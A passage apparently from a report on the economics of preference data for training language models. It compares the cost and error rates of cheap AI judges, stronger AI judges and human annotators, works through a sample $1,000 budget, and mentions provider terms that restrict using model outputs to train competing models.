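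The comparison is rough because the answers and instructions differed in length. But at the 2026 rate, judging a pair costs about 0.2 cents. That would be at least a tenth of the human price only if a person who took one minute per pair earned $1.20 an hour or less. Lee and colleagues' estimate therefore now greatly understates the savings from cheap AI judges.

Writing the answers has become a larger part of the cost. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, sampling 500,000 answers cost about $6,000, or 1.2 cents each. The total was a small fraction of what was spent on GPT-4, but 1.2 cents is about twelve times the cost of judging an answer with Gemini 3 Flash.

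### Three ways to spend $1,000

Suppose a cheap judge costs 0.2 cents per pair and makes random errors on 30% of pairs. A better judge costs 4 cents, like GPT-4o in the Tülu 3 recipe, and is wrong on 20%. A person costs $1 and is wrong on 10%. The human price and all three error rates are assumptions. The table shows how many pairs $1,000 would buy and, in brackets, the equivalent number of clean pairs. The last column adds 2.4 cents per pair for writing the answers, at the 2024 rate.

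| Labeller | Answers already available | Answers still to write |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge | 500,000 (80,000) | 38,000 (6,200) |
| Better judge | 25,000 (9,000) | 15,600 (5,600) |
| Person | 1,000 (640) | 980 (620) |

If the answers already exist, the cheaper judge provides about nine times as much information for the same money as the better one. If the team also has to generate the answers, the two judges provide nearly the same amount, because the better judge wastes fewer pairs and therefore fewer answers. If generating answers cost less, the cheaper judge would regain some of its advantage.

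The difference in results is smaller than these ratios. If Aouad and colleagues' formula applies to clean-pair equivalents, which is a rough use of it, 80,000 clean pairs would give a gain 11% larger than 9,000 would and 32% larger than 640 would. A consistent bias in the cheap judge could easily cancel that advantage.

A better judge may improve the student only slightly. Tülu 3 used five models to label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a student on each set of labels. The students' average scores ranged only from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, reached 57.2. For general chat data, a mid-priced judge may be enough, and the money might be better spent on new prompts or better response pairs.

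Some of the budget should still go to human labels. With $100, people could label 100 randomly chosen pairs, which would measure the judge's rate of agreement with people to within about 9 percentage points, enough to reveal a serious mismatch. If agreement is low, people can also label the pairs the judge probably got wrong, as in RLTHF.

How annotators work matters as much as how many labels they produce. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. When the same annotators also had search engines, other tools and a guideline for each pair, they raised it by 3.2 points. Careful labels cost more than quick ones, but quick labels may improve the model too little to be worth buying, even in large numbers.

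A provider's terms can also prevent a team from using its model as a judge. In 2025, the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restricted customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. A team that plans to train on a commercial model's scores or critiques needs to check the provider's current terms and the licences of any public feedback data it adds.
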